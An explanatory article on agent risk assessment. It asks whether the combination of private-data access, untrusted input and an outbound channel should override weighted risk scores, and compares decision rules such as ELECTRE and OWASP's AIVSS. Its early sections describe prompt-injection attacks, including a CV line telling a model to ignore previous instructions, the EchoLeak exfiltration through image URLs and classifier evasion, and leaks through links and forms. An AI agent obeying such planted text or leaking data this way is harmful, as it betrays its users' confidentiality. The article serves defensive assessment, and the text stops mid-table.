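# When a dangerous combination of agent capabilities should override an averaged risk score

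## The three conditions and the attack they make possible

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as email, a web browser or a code shell. Companies use agents to answer mail, search internal files and write software. To judge an agent's risk before it goes into use, some assessors rate it on a list of factors and combine the ratings into one score. Others look for particular combinations of abilities and treat a match as decisive, whatever the score. In the best-known combination, the agent can read private data, takes in text that a stranger may have written, and can send data out. An attacker who gets text to such an agent may be able to make it leak the private data it reads.

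### Why an agent can follow a stranger's instructions

The word "agent" has no settled definition. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives a working definition of an agent as a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks for a user. A language model by itself only produces text. Software around it, called the harness, detects tool requests in that text, runs the tools and adds the results to the model's input. An agent asked to reply to last week's invoice may search the mailbox, read the messages it finds, look up a payment record and draft an answer. The search results, messages and payment record all enter the same stream of text as the user's request.

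Microsoft (2025), describing its own defences, explains that an application joins outside text, such as a web page, to the user's instruction and passes the model the combination. If an attacker wrote part of it, the model may treat that part as instructions too. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV ordering the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application, and the model obeys. Prompt injection is text planted in what a model reads that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. It differs from jailbreaking, in which users themselves try to talk a model out of its rules.

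Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into an ordinary form field and the database runs it. Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which fix the structure of the command before any user input arrives, so the database cannot read the input as a command. David C argues that language models have no equivalent fix. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process marks some of the text as instructions and the rest as data. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) attributes the difference to ordinary language lacking a grammar like SQL's, which lets a parser tell code from data.

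Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, proved a limit of this kind. A model converts each token into a list of numbers, and it uses the same conversion for the developer's instructions and for a stranger's text. Imagine an ideal observer who sees only the numbers and must say which of the two sources they came from, each source being equally likely. The observer's lowest possible error rate is

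½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sources' numbers lie, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap at all). With a TV of 0.98 the observer errs once in a hundred times. Words like "should" and "write" turn up in instructions and in data alike and get the same numbers in both, so TV falls short of 1 and the error never reaches zero.

The proof is weaker for the model's deeper layers, where the numbers for each word also reflect its context, because Pant and colleagues assume that the two sources overlap there instead of deriving it. Their conclusion rules out a perfect guarantee from inside the model, which is a narrower claim than "prompt injection is unsolvable." It gives no figure for how often attacks succeed, and it does not cover designs in which a separate program, outside the model, decides which tool calls to allow. Even if someone managed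 to separate instructions from data, the agent would not be fully secure. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that false data can still corrupt what an agent does, for instance by putting a wrong value into a tool call, without the agent obeying any planted instruction.

The attack success rate depends heavily on the model and on who runs the test. The Decoder, citing Anthropic's system card, reported that attacks on Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios and succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts in a test by the security firm Gray Swan. On *FrontierBreach*, PromptArmor's benchmark of attacks planted in long office tasks, attacks on the same model succeeded 10.0% of the time. Rates on that benchmark range from 2.4% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 91.4% for Grok 4.5. Anthropic sells the model and PromptArmor sells security, so both have a commercial interest in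 the results, but the gap between zero and 10% probably comes more from differences in the tasks and attacks.

According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective prompt injection attacks now look like social engineering, the tricks fraudsters use on office staff. One email that outside researchers reported to the company posed as a routine follow-up about restructuring documents, and it worked half the time in testing. To catch such a message, a filter that screens incoming text has to recognise a lie. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). The best models have become much harder to hijack since then, but an assessor still has to assume that some attack will get through and ask what the attacker could do next.

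### The three conditions

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Willison (2025) uses the term "lethal trifecta" for a combination of three properties that lets an attacker steal data through an agent.

The first condition is access to private data, meaning anything the agent's owner would not want a stranger to have. An assistant that searches its user's mailbox meets this condition, as does a coding agent that opens a company's private repository. Stored memories of past conversations also count, though people who would never connect a chatbot to their files may overlook them.

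The second condition is exposure to untrusted input. An agent meets this condition when text or images that an attacker could control can reach the model. Everyday examples are an email from an unknown sender and a web page the agent opens to answer a question. Anthropic counts a web page's embedded documents, advertisements and scripts as separate routes for an attack. The planted text doesn't have to come from a criminal. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, December 2026) reported that Alibaba Cloud had been sending AI agents prompts that asked for local data and the agents' operating instructions. The company said this was part of its measures against abuse and that it would stop.

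The third condition is an outbound channel, meaning any way for the agent to send data outside its owner's control. For example, the agent could send an email or write to a public code repository, where the attacker can read the data.

Other outbound channels do not look like sending. To display an image, a browser requests it from a server, and the request contains the image's full address. If an attacker gets an agent to include in its answer an image hosted on the attacker's server, with a password at the end of the address, the password is recorded in the server's log as soon as the answer appears on the screen. A link can carry data in the same way, but the user has to click it. Microsoft lists both methods and also notes that an agent can leak a single bit of information by using or not using a tool that has an effect the attacker can observe.

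Developers who know about these channels still miss some. Willison keeps a running collection of such cases, and several from 2026 involve a product whose makers had already closed the obvious route:

- The email product Superhuman AI restricted where images could load from, but the permitted sites included Google's document domain. A planted email used that opening to submit the contents of dozens of private messages to the attacker's Google Form.
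- Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send email without approval only to the user's own inbox. Images in those messages leaked data when the user opened them.
- Anthropic had barred Claude from visiting web addresses of its own composing. The researcher Ayush Paul built a site of nested links, one per letter, and got Claude to spell out its user's name, home city and employer by choosing which links to follow.

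An assessor needs to check the agent's list of tools, what its display loads, and which addresses the display permits before writing "no outbound channel" on a form.

One tool can meet more than one condition. An agent that can read a mailbox has access to both private data and text from strangers, and lacks only an outbound channel. Willison describes a connector for GitHub, the code-hosting site, that met all three conditions because it could read public bug reports, access private repositories and publish proposed changes to code.

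### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, told Microsoft about a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. They called it EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). To answer an employee's question, Copilot searches the organisation's own material for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account of the attack.

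The attack began with an email that anyone outside the organisation could send. The researchers got past Microsoft's classifier for prompt injections by addressing the instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning AI. They also divided the email into many sections on topics that employees commonly ask about, such as onboarding and leave, so that Copilot's search would be likely to retrieve it. When an employee later asked Copilot about one of those topics, the email entered the model's input alongside internal material. The planted instructions made Copilot write the most sensitive information it could find there into the address of an image. The employee's browser then requested the image, which sent the data to the attacker. The attack required no click, but the employee did have to use Copilot.

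All three conditions held. The private data was whatever was in Copilot's context, which could include mail, stored files, internal sites and Teams chats. The untrusted input was the email, and the outbound channel was the image. A quick look at Copilot's abilities would have misled an assessor about the outbound channel, because Copilot could not send email on its own (Reddy and Gujral, 2025, *EchoLeak*).

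Without an outbound channel, the theft fails. This is the best supported of the counterfactuals because the researchers ran into it themselves. Microsoft's settings allowed images only from approved sites, which at first stopped the browser from contacting the attacker's server. An attacker could still have shown the employee a link, but the theft would have required a click. The attack became automatic when the researchers found a Microsoft Teams address on the approved list that would fetch any other address on request. If both links and images had been blocked, Copilot would have shown the employee an odd answer and the data would have stayed inside the company. The injection would still have worked, and a hijacked assistant can mislead its user without sending data out.

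Without untrusted input, the attacker would have had no way to give the model instructions, because only employees could use Copilot. Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Microsoft's patches added options to keep Copilot from using external communications in some contexts. An assistant restricted in this way overlooks relevant mail from customers and suppliers. Without access to private data, Copilot would have had nothing worth stealing. Few firms would buy a workplace assistant that can't use private data, although an administrator can partly limit that use by labelling sensitive files and barring Copilot from summarising them.

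Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and the details became public on June 11. The company found no sign that anyone had used it against a customer, so EchoLeak is known only as a demonstration on a real product. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of prompt injection weaponised to extract data from a production system. That claim is too strong if demonstrations count, since Willison lists successful ones against ChatGPT and Google Bard from 2023. Ravia makes the narrower claim that it was the first case in a major AI product that needed no specific action from the victim and had no tight limit on what could leak.

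### What a risk assessment is for

An agent risk assessment commonly informs four kinds of decision. The assessor may approve the agent as it stands or restrict it. The Frontier Model Forum suggests limits such as letting an email agent process only messages from trusted senders or write only to approved recipients. The assessor may also refuse the agent. David C writes that if a system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model. Finally, the assessor may rank known problems for repair. Lee (2026), in *Ready. Fire!! Aim*, a talk for the security-testing company IOActive, argues that organisations already know of more flaws than they can fix, but lack knowledge of which ones an attacker can reach and what those would cost.

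The people who make these assessments have different options. A developer can redesign the agent. A company that deploys one can cut its permissions or decline to use it, and an individual user can at least choose which accounts to connect. To the best of Ravia's knowledge, no administrator's setting would have prevented EchoLeak, so Microsoft's customers could do little except limit their use of Copilot or stop using it. Outside firms also publish ratings for buyers. Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026) carries a notice for the company's ratings of 100 enterprise agents, which use a method meant for procurement and tracking security over time.

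Assessors can score the same facts differently. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records that Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 on the standard severity scale for software flaws, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows that the US cybersecurity agency CISA instead judged that there was no known exploitation, that the attack could run automatically, and that its technical impact was total.

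Those numbers describe one flaw. A score for a whole agent has to cover much more, which can hide the three conditions. Suppose an assessor marks an agent from 0 (safe) to 10 (dangerous) on ten factors. The agent gets 10 for each of the three conditions and 1 for each of the other seven, because its vendor encrypts stored files, keeps good logs, answers bug reports quickly and so on. The average is a reassuring 3.7, yet encryption and good logs would not have stopped EchoLeak. A rule that checks only for the three conditions ignores everything else. It treats an agent built on Gemini 4 Carbon the same as one built on Grok 4.5, although PromptArmor's attacks succeeded nearly forty times as often against the Grok agent.

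Averaging is a compensatory rule, meaning that a good value on one factor can offset a bad value on another. Under a non-compensatory rule, nothing can offset certain bad values or combinations. Willison's advice to avoid having all three conditions together is a non-compensatory rule. Since a score averages many factors and this attack needs only three, the question is which rule should take precedence.

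## Decision rules that allow trade-offs and rules that do not

Suppose an assessor scores three agents on six factors, each from 0 (safe) to 10 (dangerous). Three factors are private data, untrusted input and the outbound channel. The others are autonomy (how much the agent does without asking), weak logging, and weak approval, which scores high when nobody has to confirm the agent's actions.

| Agent | Private data | Untrusted input | Outbound channel | Autonomy | Weak logging | Weak approval | Mean |
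|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8 | 8 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Y | 9 | 0 | 9 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6.5 |
| Z | 4 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 7.8 |

X could be a mail assistant in a careful firm. Y works on confidential files that only employees can write to. Z answers customers' messages using moderately sensitive order records, with almost no supervision. A combination rule that flags every agent scoring at least 5 on all three conditions flags only X, which has the lowest mean. A cut-off of 5 on the mean flags Y and Z but not X.

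*Establishing the laws of preferential choice behavior* (Bhatia, Loomes and Read, 2021) classifies more than 150 of the hundreds of formal rules that researchers have proposed for comparing options. The rules that matter most here are simple enough to apply by hand.

### The weighted sum

The weighted sum multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results:

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆x₆

Here x₁ to x₆ are the scores, and the weights w₁ to w₆ add up to 1. The mean is the special case in which every weight is 1/6. The ratio of two weights determines how much a change in one score can offset a change in the other. With equal weights, improving an agent's logs by one point offsets one added point of risk on private data.

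Bouyssou, Marchant and colleagues (2015), in *Modelling Preferences*, describe a more general version that uses a separate curve to turn each score into a value, then adds the values, so the exchange rate can change along the scale. In their example, a car buyer would pay €1,000 to cut acceleration time from 31 seconds to 30, and the same amount to cut it from 28.9 seconds to 28.7.

Adding factor scores works only if the assessor can rank all the options, possibly with ties, and the rankings are consistent. If A ranks above B and B ranks above C, then A must rank above C. The rankings must also satisfy independence, which means that if two options have the same score on some factor, changing that shared score must not change which option ranks higher.

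Independence can fail for the three conditions. Suppose two agents both read private data. The first also reads strangers' text and keeps good logs, while the second reads only trusted text and keeps poor logs. If both have an outbound channel, the first is the greater worry because it meets all three conditions. If neither has one, an assessor could reasonably worry more about the second because of its poor logs. The ranking would then reverse when the agents' shared score on the outbound channel changes, and no sum of separate values can reproduce that, whatever the shape of the value curves.

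Putting more weight on the three conditions helps in some cases but not all. If each condition gets a weight of 0.3 and the other three factors share the remaining 0.1, X scores highest at 7.3, followed by Z at 6.9 and Y at 6.1. But suppose one agent scores 5 on each condition, three others each score 10 on two conditions and 0 on a different third, and all four score the same on the other factors. The average score on each condition across the three incomplete agents is 6.7, so with any positive weights, at least one of them gets a higher weighted sum than the agent that has all three conditions.

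### Cut-offs and priorities

A conjunctive rule sets a cut-off for each factor on a list and requires a score to reach every one:

flag if x₁ ≥ t₁ and x₂ ≥ t₂ and x₃ ≥ t₃

A disjunctive rule replaces the "and" of a conjunctive rule with "or", so a single high score is enough. The psychologist Robyn Dawes analysed both rules in 1964 while studying how institutions select people. *Situational Influences on Nonlinear Information Processing* (Ogilvie, 1978) gives the example of pilot applicants, whose intelligence cannot make up for poor eyesight.

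With cut-offs of 5 on the three conditions, the conjunctive rule flags X and the disjunctive rule flags all three agents. The choice of which factors to include matters as much as the choice of "and" or "or". A conjunctive rule covering all six factors would flag none of the agents, because X has good controls, Y reads no untrusted input, and Z scores 4 for private data.

The original rule also passes Z because of that 4, and would flag it if the score were one point higher. Two competent assessors could easily differ by a point on how sensitive a set of order records is, so whether Z is flagged could depend on who scores it. Any yes-or-no rule, including a cut-off on the mean, has a threshold where a small change in a score can change the result. But under the combination rule, nothing else about the agent can shift that threshold, so Z's three 9s for autonomy and poor controls make no difference.

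A lexicographic rule orders the factors by priority. The agent with the higher score on the first factor ranks as riskier, and later factors only break ties. With private data first, the order is Y, X, Z. With untrusted input first and private data second, it is X, Z, Y. The rule allows no trade-off between a higher-priority factor and a lower-priority one, but it doesn't detect combinations, since Y comes first in one of these orders without meeting all three conditions.

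In 1969, Amos Tversky studied a version of the lexicographic rule that treats small differences as ties. It can produce circular rankings, even though ignoring small differences seems sensible when scores are rough. Suppose agents are compared on private data first, a difference of 1 counts as a tie, and the untrusted input score breaks ties. Agents A, B and C score 6, 7 and 8 on private data and 9, 5 and 1 on untrusted input. A ranks above B and B ranks above C, both on untrusted input, but C ranks above A because their private data scores differ by 2.

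### The minimum and the product

The minimum takes the lowest of the listed scores:

M = min(x₁, x₂, x₃)

The minimum score across the three conditions is 8 for X, 0 for Y and 4 for Z. With a cut-off of 5, the minimum gives the same verdicts as the conjunctive rule, but it also shows that Z fell just short and Y fell far short. Reporting the minimum alongside the verdict warns the reader about Z without losing any information.

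The product multiplies the scores instead:

P = x₁ × x₂ × x₃

Multiplying the three scores gives 512 for X, 256 for Z and 0 for Y. An agent with exactly 5 on each condition would get 125. If the assessor uses that as the cut-off, the rule flags both X and Z, because Z's two 8s more than make up for its 4.

In 1970 the psychologist Hillel Einhorn used a weighted product as a smooth approximation to the conjunctive rule. As Ogilvie writes it, the logarithm of the overall judgement is a weighted sum of the logarithms of the scores, which is the same as raising each score to a power and multiplying the results. A very low score lowers the result much more than it would in an ordinary sum. High scores can still compensate for any low score above 0, because taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, although Einhorn classed the model as non-compensatory. For example, an agent with scores of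 2, 8 and 8 gets 128 and would be over the cut-off, even though it has only slight access to private data.

The product therefore depends heavily on what 0 means. On a scale from 1 to 11, each score would be one higher and Y's product would be 100 instead of 0 for the same agent. Multiplying makes sense when 0 means a true absence and 8 means twice as much as 4, as would be true of probabilities. The factors also have to belong together. If the assessor multiplied all six, Z would score more than 360 times as high as X, because multiplying by X's three 1s for good controls leaves its product unchanged.

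| Rule | X | Y | Z | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of six factors, cut-off 5 | 4.5 | 6.5 | 7.8 | Y, Z |
| All three conditions at least 5 | yes | no | no | X |
| Any of the three conditions at least 5 | yes | yes | yes | X, Y, Z |
| Priority order, private data first | 2nd | 1st | 3rd | ranking only |
| Minimum of the three conditions, cut-off 5 | 8 | 0 | 4 | X |
| Product of the three conditions, cut-off 125 | 512 | 0 | 256 | X, Z |

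### The veto in ELECTRE

In some methods, most factors count toward the result and a few of them can also block it. The best known are the ELECTRE methods, which Bernard Roy began developing in the 1960s. They compare options in pairs to determine whether there is enough support for concluding that option a is at least as good as option b.

The case for the claim is its concordance: the total weight of the factors on which a does at least as well as b, or falls short by too little to matter. The case against is its discordance, which comes from factors on which a is much worse. If a falls behind b on any one factor by more than that factor's veto threshold, the claim fails, however many other factors support it. In the simplest version, a outranks b when

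c(a, b) ≥ λ, and on no factor j does b beat a by more than vⱼ

where c is the concordance, λ is the required majority (at least half the total weight) and vⱼ is the veto threshold.

Figueira, Greco and colleagues (2010), in *Electre Methods*, compare two options on four equally weighted factors. Higher scores are better, unlike in risk scoring. The first option scores 9.5, 9.5, 8.1 and 5.4, and the second scores 8.3, 8.3, 7.3 and 8.5. The weighted sum puts the first option ahead, 8.125 to 8.100, because its three small leads together outweigh its deficit of 3.1 on the last factor. With a veto threshold of 3, that deficit alone defeats the claim that the first option is at least as good as the second.

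The method supports the opposite claim, that the second option outranks the first. The second option gets full credit on the last two factors because it leads on one and trails by only 0.8 on the other. On the first two it trails by 1.2, which the method treats as a slight disadvantage and gives 80% credit. The concordance is therefore 0.9 (the paper prints 0.800, an arithmetic error), which exceeds the required majority of 0.8.

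A later variant, ELECTRE III, makes the veto gradual. A discordance index d rises from 0 to 1 as the deficit on a factor grows from clearly noticeable to intolerable. If d is larger than the concordance c, the method multiplies c by (1 − d)/(1 − c). *A theoretical look at Electre Tri-nB and related sorting models* (Bouyssou, Marchant and Pirlot, 2021) gives an example in which c is 2/3 and an option needs 0.6 to be acceptable. If the option scores 2 on its weakest factor, d is 0.5 and it passes at 0.67. If it scores 1.5, d is 0.75 and the result falls to 0.5, so it fails. There is still a cutoff on the weakest factor, but it now depends on how well the option does on the others.

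A veto threshold has to be chosen, because it cannot be measured the way a cost can. Roy and Bouyssou (1986), in *Comparison of two decision-aid models applied to a nuclear power plant siting*, applied ELECTRE III to nine possible sites for a nuclear plant and described such thresholds as positions that the decision-maker deliberately takes. They set theirs partly by judgement, making the thresholds for the less important factors so large that they had no effect, and then reran the analysis with more than 100 sets of parameters to see which conclusions held. An assessor who picks 5 as the cut-off for private data is also making a judgement, and could test it by rerunning the assessment with many other settings.

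ELECTRE has a drawback for anyone who must publish ratings. It compares options rather than scoring each one, and some pairs may remain incomparable, so Figueira and colleagues advise against using it when each option needs a score.

A veto on any single factor also fails to isolate the lethal trifecta. The version of ELECTRE that sorts options into categories compares each option with a boundary profile. Suppose the profile is a risk score of 4 on every factor, the factors have equal weight, and an agent passes if it meets the profile on at least half of them. Without vetoes, X passes because of its three good controls, while Y and Z fail because each meets the profile on only one factor. The mean gave the same results. A veto on private data scores of 8 or more would stop X, but it would also stop every agent with similar access that never reads a stranger's text. The danger comes from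 combining three scores that are each tolerable alone. To catch it with a veto, the assessor would have to add the lowest of the three scores as a separate factor and apply the veto to that factor.

### The noncompensatory sorting model

Bouyssou and Marchant (2005), in *An axiomatic approach to noncompensatory sorting methods in MCDM, I*, analysed a more general model that handles combinations directly (MCDM is short for multiple-criteria decision-making). It sorts options into two categories, such as acceptable and unacceptable, in two steps:

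1. For each factor i, the assessor chooses a set Aᵢ of satisfactory levels.
2. The assessor also draws up a list F of the groups of factors that are sufficient when all their levels are satisfactory. Adding a factor to a sufficient group must leave it sufficient.

An option x is acceptable exactly when

{i : xᵢ is in Aᵢ} is in F

To be acceptable, an option must be satisfactory on a set of factors that forms one of the sufficient groups. For the three agents, suppose that any score below 5 is satisfactory and that a group is sufficient if it contains at least one of private data, untrusted input and the outbound channel. X is unacceptable because it is satisfactory only on autonomy, logging and approval. Y is acceptable because it is satisfactory on untrusted input, and Z because it is satisfactory on private data.

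The model is non-compensatory, meaning that improving an unacceptable option on a factor where it is already satisfactory never helps. Lowering X's weak-logging score from 1 to 0 changes nothing, whereas every improvement counts in a weighted sum.

Bouyssou and Marchant proved that this model can produce a set of sorting decisions exactly when those decisions satisfy two axioms. The first, linearity, requires the levels of each factor to have a consistent order. If a private-data score of 4 is better than 8 for one agent, it can't be worse for another. A weighted sum with a cut-off also satisfies linearity. The second axiom, which they call 2-gradedness, allows each factor at most two levels that differ in their effect on the outcome, and a weighted sum need not satisfy it.

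The assessor therefore gives up almost all the detail in the scores. A 5 for private data counts the same as a 10, and a 4 counts the same as a 0. Y's 0 means that no outsider can plant instructions in what it reads, while Z's 4 means that an attacker who hijacks it will still get something, though less valuable than payroll records. Under the model, both scores count as the absence of a condition.

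A rule can add scores and still prevent trade-offs. Bouyssou and Marchant show that a conjunctive rule can be written as a sum if the cut-offs are applied first. For example, an agent gets one point for each of three conditions on which it scores at least 5, and is flagged if its total is more than 2.5. Converting scores to points discards how far each score is from the cut-off, so a very high score on one condition can't offset a low score on another.

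A team could also check the two conditions against its past decisions by looking for a factor on which three different levels led to different outcomes. If it finds one, no rule with a single cut-off per factor can reproduce those decisions, and the team should either change the rule or ask why its judgements made finer distinctions than the rule allows.

The second version of the model adds a veto. Each factor may have a set Vᵢ of levels so bad that any one of them makes the option unacceptable, regardless of the other factors. For example, the assessor could reject any agent that scores 9 or more for weak approval. Z would then fail, Y would still pass with its 7, and X would fail as before. The matching condition allows a third level on each factor, provided that the worst of the three always makes the option unacceptable.

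An assessor who wants to approve some agents, restrict others and refuse the rest needs three categories. *An axiomatic approach to noncompensatory sorting methods in MCDM, II* (Bouyssou and Marchant, 2005) extends the two-category model to any finite number of ordered categories.

### The mirror image

"Flag an agent if all three conditions are present" is the same rule as "pass an agent if any one of them is absent", so a rule that is conjunctive for flagging is disjunctive for passing. More generally, Bouyssou and Marchant point out that the two categories in their model without a veto play symmetrical roles, and that calling one of them satisfactory is arbitrary.

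The first wording makes the rule sound strict, and for X it is, because neither good logging nor careful approval can offset the combination. The second wording shows how lenient the same rule can be. Because Y lacks one condition, it would pass even with 10 on all five of its other factors. This is reasonable if the only concern is data theft through prompt injection and the 0 is accurate. But Y has wide access, a lot of autonomy and weak controls, so it could delete files or send a confidential document to the wrong person by mistake, without any attacker. An assessor who wants to catch that needs another combination on the list, such as private data together with autonomy and weak approval.

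When there are several dangerous combinations, the assessor can take the lowest score within each one and then the highest of those results. For Y, the original combination gives 0 and the new one gives 7, so a cut-off of 5 now flags Y. Z still passes because its lowest score in both combinations is 4, for private data.

The mirror image also affects an argument that assessors might borrow from hiring research. Einhorn held that a conjunctive rule suits decisions in which a false positive, such as hiring someone unfit, would be a serious mistake. Ogilvie tested this by asking people to rate 40 job applicants using six sources of information. A weighted sum generally described their ratings better, although the conjunctive model did equally well in the first of two experiments when the instructions stressed the consequences of mistakes. The second experiment did not reproduce that effect,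 so the evidence for Einhorn's claim is weak.

Even if Einhorn was right, his argument supports a different rule for agents. An employer using a conjunctive rule hires only people who pass every test. The equivalent for agents would be to approve only those that score below 5 on every factor, and X, Y and Z would all fail. The combination rule is disjunctive because it approves an agent that does well on any one of the three conditions. An employer would probably think such a rule rash. For agents, it has to be justified by how the attack works, since an attacker needs all three conditions.

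A veto breaks the symmetry between the two wordings, which offers a way to deal with Z. The assessor can attach the veto to flagging instead of approval, so that a private-data score of 0 always prevents a flag. Otherwise, the assessor flags an agent if untrusted input and the outbound channel both score at least 5 and either private data or autonomy does too. Z's autonomy score of 9 now completes the combination, because its private-data score of 4 no longer counts as absence. Like the product, this rule flags X and Z and passes Y, but it does not multiply scores whose ratios may be meaningless.

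## The case for a weighted score

A combination rule either flags an agent or doesn't, and it may flag more agents than a large organisation can deal with. *Benchmarking Utility and Security of Agent Skills* (Wang, Wang and Xu, 2026) cites an audit by the security company Snyk of 3,984 public skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that give an agent a new ability. Snyk found at least one flaw in 1,467 of the skills and a critical flaw in 534. A score ranks the flawed skills, which helps people decide which to fix first.

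A score also reflects exposure that falls just short of a cut-off. One more point for private data would change the combination rule's result for agent Z, but would raise Z's mean only from 7.8 to 8.0. People who favour scoring see this as basic fairness, because a small disagreement about one input shouldn't decide the whole result.

Supporters of a weighted score also want safeguards to count. PromptArmor's benchmark showed that some models are far harder to hijack than others, and it seems odd to give two agents the same rating when their models differ that much. If an approval step lowers the score, a product team has a reason to build one. Under the combination rule, the flag stays until the team removes one of the three conditions, so a team that can't do that gains nothing from improving its controls.

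Finally, an auditor can check a weighted score line by line, see which rating raised it, change that rating and recalculate. This makes the score clearly easier to check than an expert's overall verdict, though a combination rule is even easier.

### Crude sums and expert judgement

The best evidence for scoring comes from psychology. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reviewed studies comparing experts' predictions with weighted sums, including sums whose weights nobody had tried to optimise. In one study, faculty at the University of Oregon rated 111 psychology graduate students some time after admission. The admissions committee's ratings correlated only 0.19 with the faculty's, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, though this figure covers only 23 of the students because the committee had changed its scale. An equally weighted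 sum of exam score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college correlated 0.48. A sum with statistically fitted weights correlated only 0.38 when tested on students outside the sample used to fit them.

Dawes argues that experts know what to look for but are bad at combining what they find. He cites a study by Einhorn in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. The doctors' overall ratings of severity did not predict how long the patients lived, but a statistical model that combined the individual features they had recorded did. Dawes also reports that a simple formula fitted to an expert's past judgements usually predicts outcomes better than the expert does, probably because the formula applies the expert's policy consistently.

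For agents, this suggests that a security specialist should rate each factor and a formula should combine the ratings. It also makes equal weights easier to defend. According to Dawes, fitted weights need about 15 to 20 observations per factor to outperform equal weights, so a ten-factor score would need 150 to 200 agents with known outcomes.

However, the studies concerned numerical outcomes such as faculty ratings, and Dawes adds the condition, in a footnote, that the relationship between each factor and the outcome must not depend on the values of the other factors. Good grades are a good sign whatever the exam score, but an outbound channel helps a data thief only if the agent also reads private data and untrusted text.

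Dawes adds that a sum can work even if it only approximates the true relationship, so its value here depends on how close the approximation is. Suppose that each of the three conditions is present in half of all agents, independently of the others. The number of conditions an agent meets then correlates 0.65 with whether it meets all three, which is better than any result from the Oregon study. If the assessor adds seven unrelated yes-or-no factors, each also present in half of the agents, and weights all ten equally, the correlation drops to 0.36. The extra factors may well predict other kinds of harm, but each one makes the score a worse predictor of data theft.

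### How AIVSS works

The AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) is a project of OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security. The current version dates from 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*).

AIVSS starts from a score on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the 0-to-10 severity scale on which Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3. An analyst answers fixed questions about a single flaw, such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network, whether the attacker needs an account, and how badly an attack would damage confidentiality. A standard table, based on expert judgements of severity, converts the answers into a base score.

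The assessor then rates the agent on ten factors: autonomy, breadth of tools, reliance on natural language, contextual awareness, unpredictability, opacity, memory, changing identity, interaction with other agents, and self-modification. Each gets 0, 0.5 or 1. For autonomy, 0 means a human approves every action, 0.5 means the agent acts alone only in non-critical or sandboxed work, and 1 means it acts alone in production or critical systems.

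The factors close part of the gap between the base score and 10:

uplift = (10 − base) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

score = (base + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are using the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit or a detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. OWASP recommends 0.97 by default, partly because a prompt injection is ordinary language that anyone can copy. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. Its default is 1.00, and an assessor who wants a lower figure has to show that the safeguards work.

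OWASP motivates the formula with a database flaw that has a base score of 8.0. The flaw is dangerous in a passive reporting tool but catastrophic in an agent that can read the database and email its contents to a competitor. If the agent's ten ratings add up to 5 and the threat multiplier is 0.97, the gap of 2.0 gives an uplift of 2.0 × 0.5 × 0.97 = 0.97. The score is then 8.97, which rounds to 9.0, the minimum for the top severity band, Critical. Partial mitigation would cut it to 7.4 (High) and strong mitigation to 6.0 (Medium).

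In this case, the assessor's opinion of the safeguards affects the score more than all ten factors together. The factors could add at most 1.9 points, while strong mitigation removes 3.0. The final score is then lower than the flaw's base score of 8.0, which doesn't take the agent into account and which OWASP describes as a floor. Strong mitigation multiplies the score by 0.67, which reduces even the maximum of 10 to 6.7. No flaw can therefore score above Medium once the assessor accepts that mitigation is strong.

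That gives a lot of credit to safeguards that might fail. An assessor could reasonably have rated Microsoft's defences as strong mitigation until the EchoLeak researchers got past them.

### What the ten factors leave out

None of the ten factors is specifically about private data or untrusted input. Breadth of tools is the closest to an outbound channel, but an agent with read-only tools scores 0 on it. The Copilot that EchoLeak exploited searched internal files and couldn't send email on its own, so an assessor might well have given it a 0. Contextual awareness measures how broadly an agent uses its surroundings to make decisions, not whether a stranger wrote any of what the agent reads.

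The three conditions can still affect the score through the CVSS base. The confidentiality question covers private data, and the questions on network access and privileges partly indicate whether an outsider can plant text. But CVSS describes a particular flaw, so the assessor must first identify one. Suppose two agents have identical ratings on all ten factors, but one reads strangers' email and the other reads only documents written by staff. Their factor sums are the same, so their overall scores will differ only if the assessor thinks to give them different base scores.

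An earlier draft, version 0.5, combined the two parts differently. OWASP took what it called a "simple, transparent average" of the base and the factor sum, and then applied the threat multiplier:

score = ((base + factor sum) ÷ 2) × threat multiplier

With a base of 8.0, a factor sum of 5 and a multiplier of 0.97, that gives 6.3, compared with 9.0 under version 0.8. Both versions work through the same ten types of risk, and the change raised every score. Half of them appear here, all with the same base in both versions:

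| Type of risk | CVSS base | Version 0.5 | Version 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
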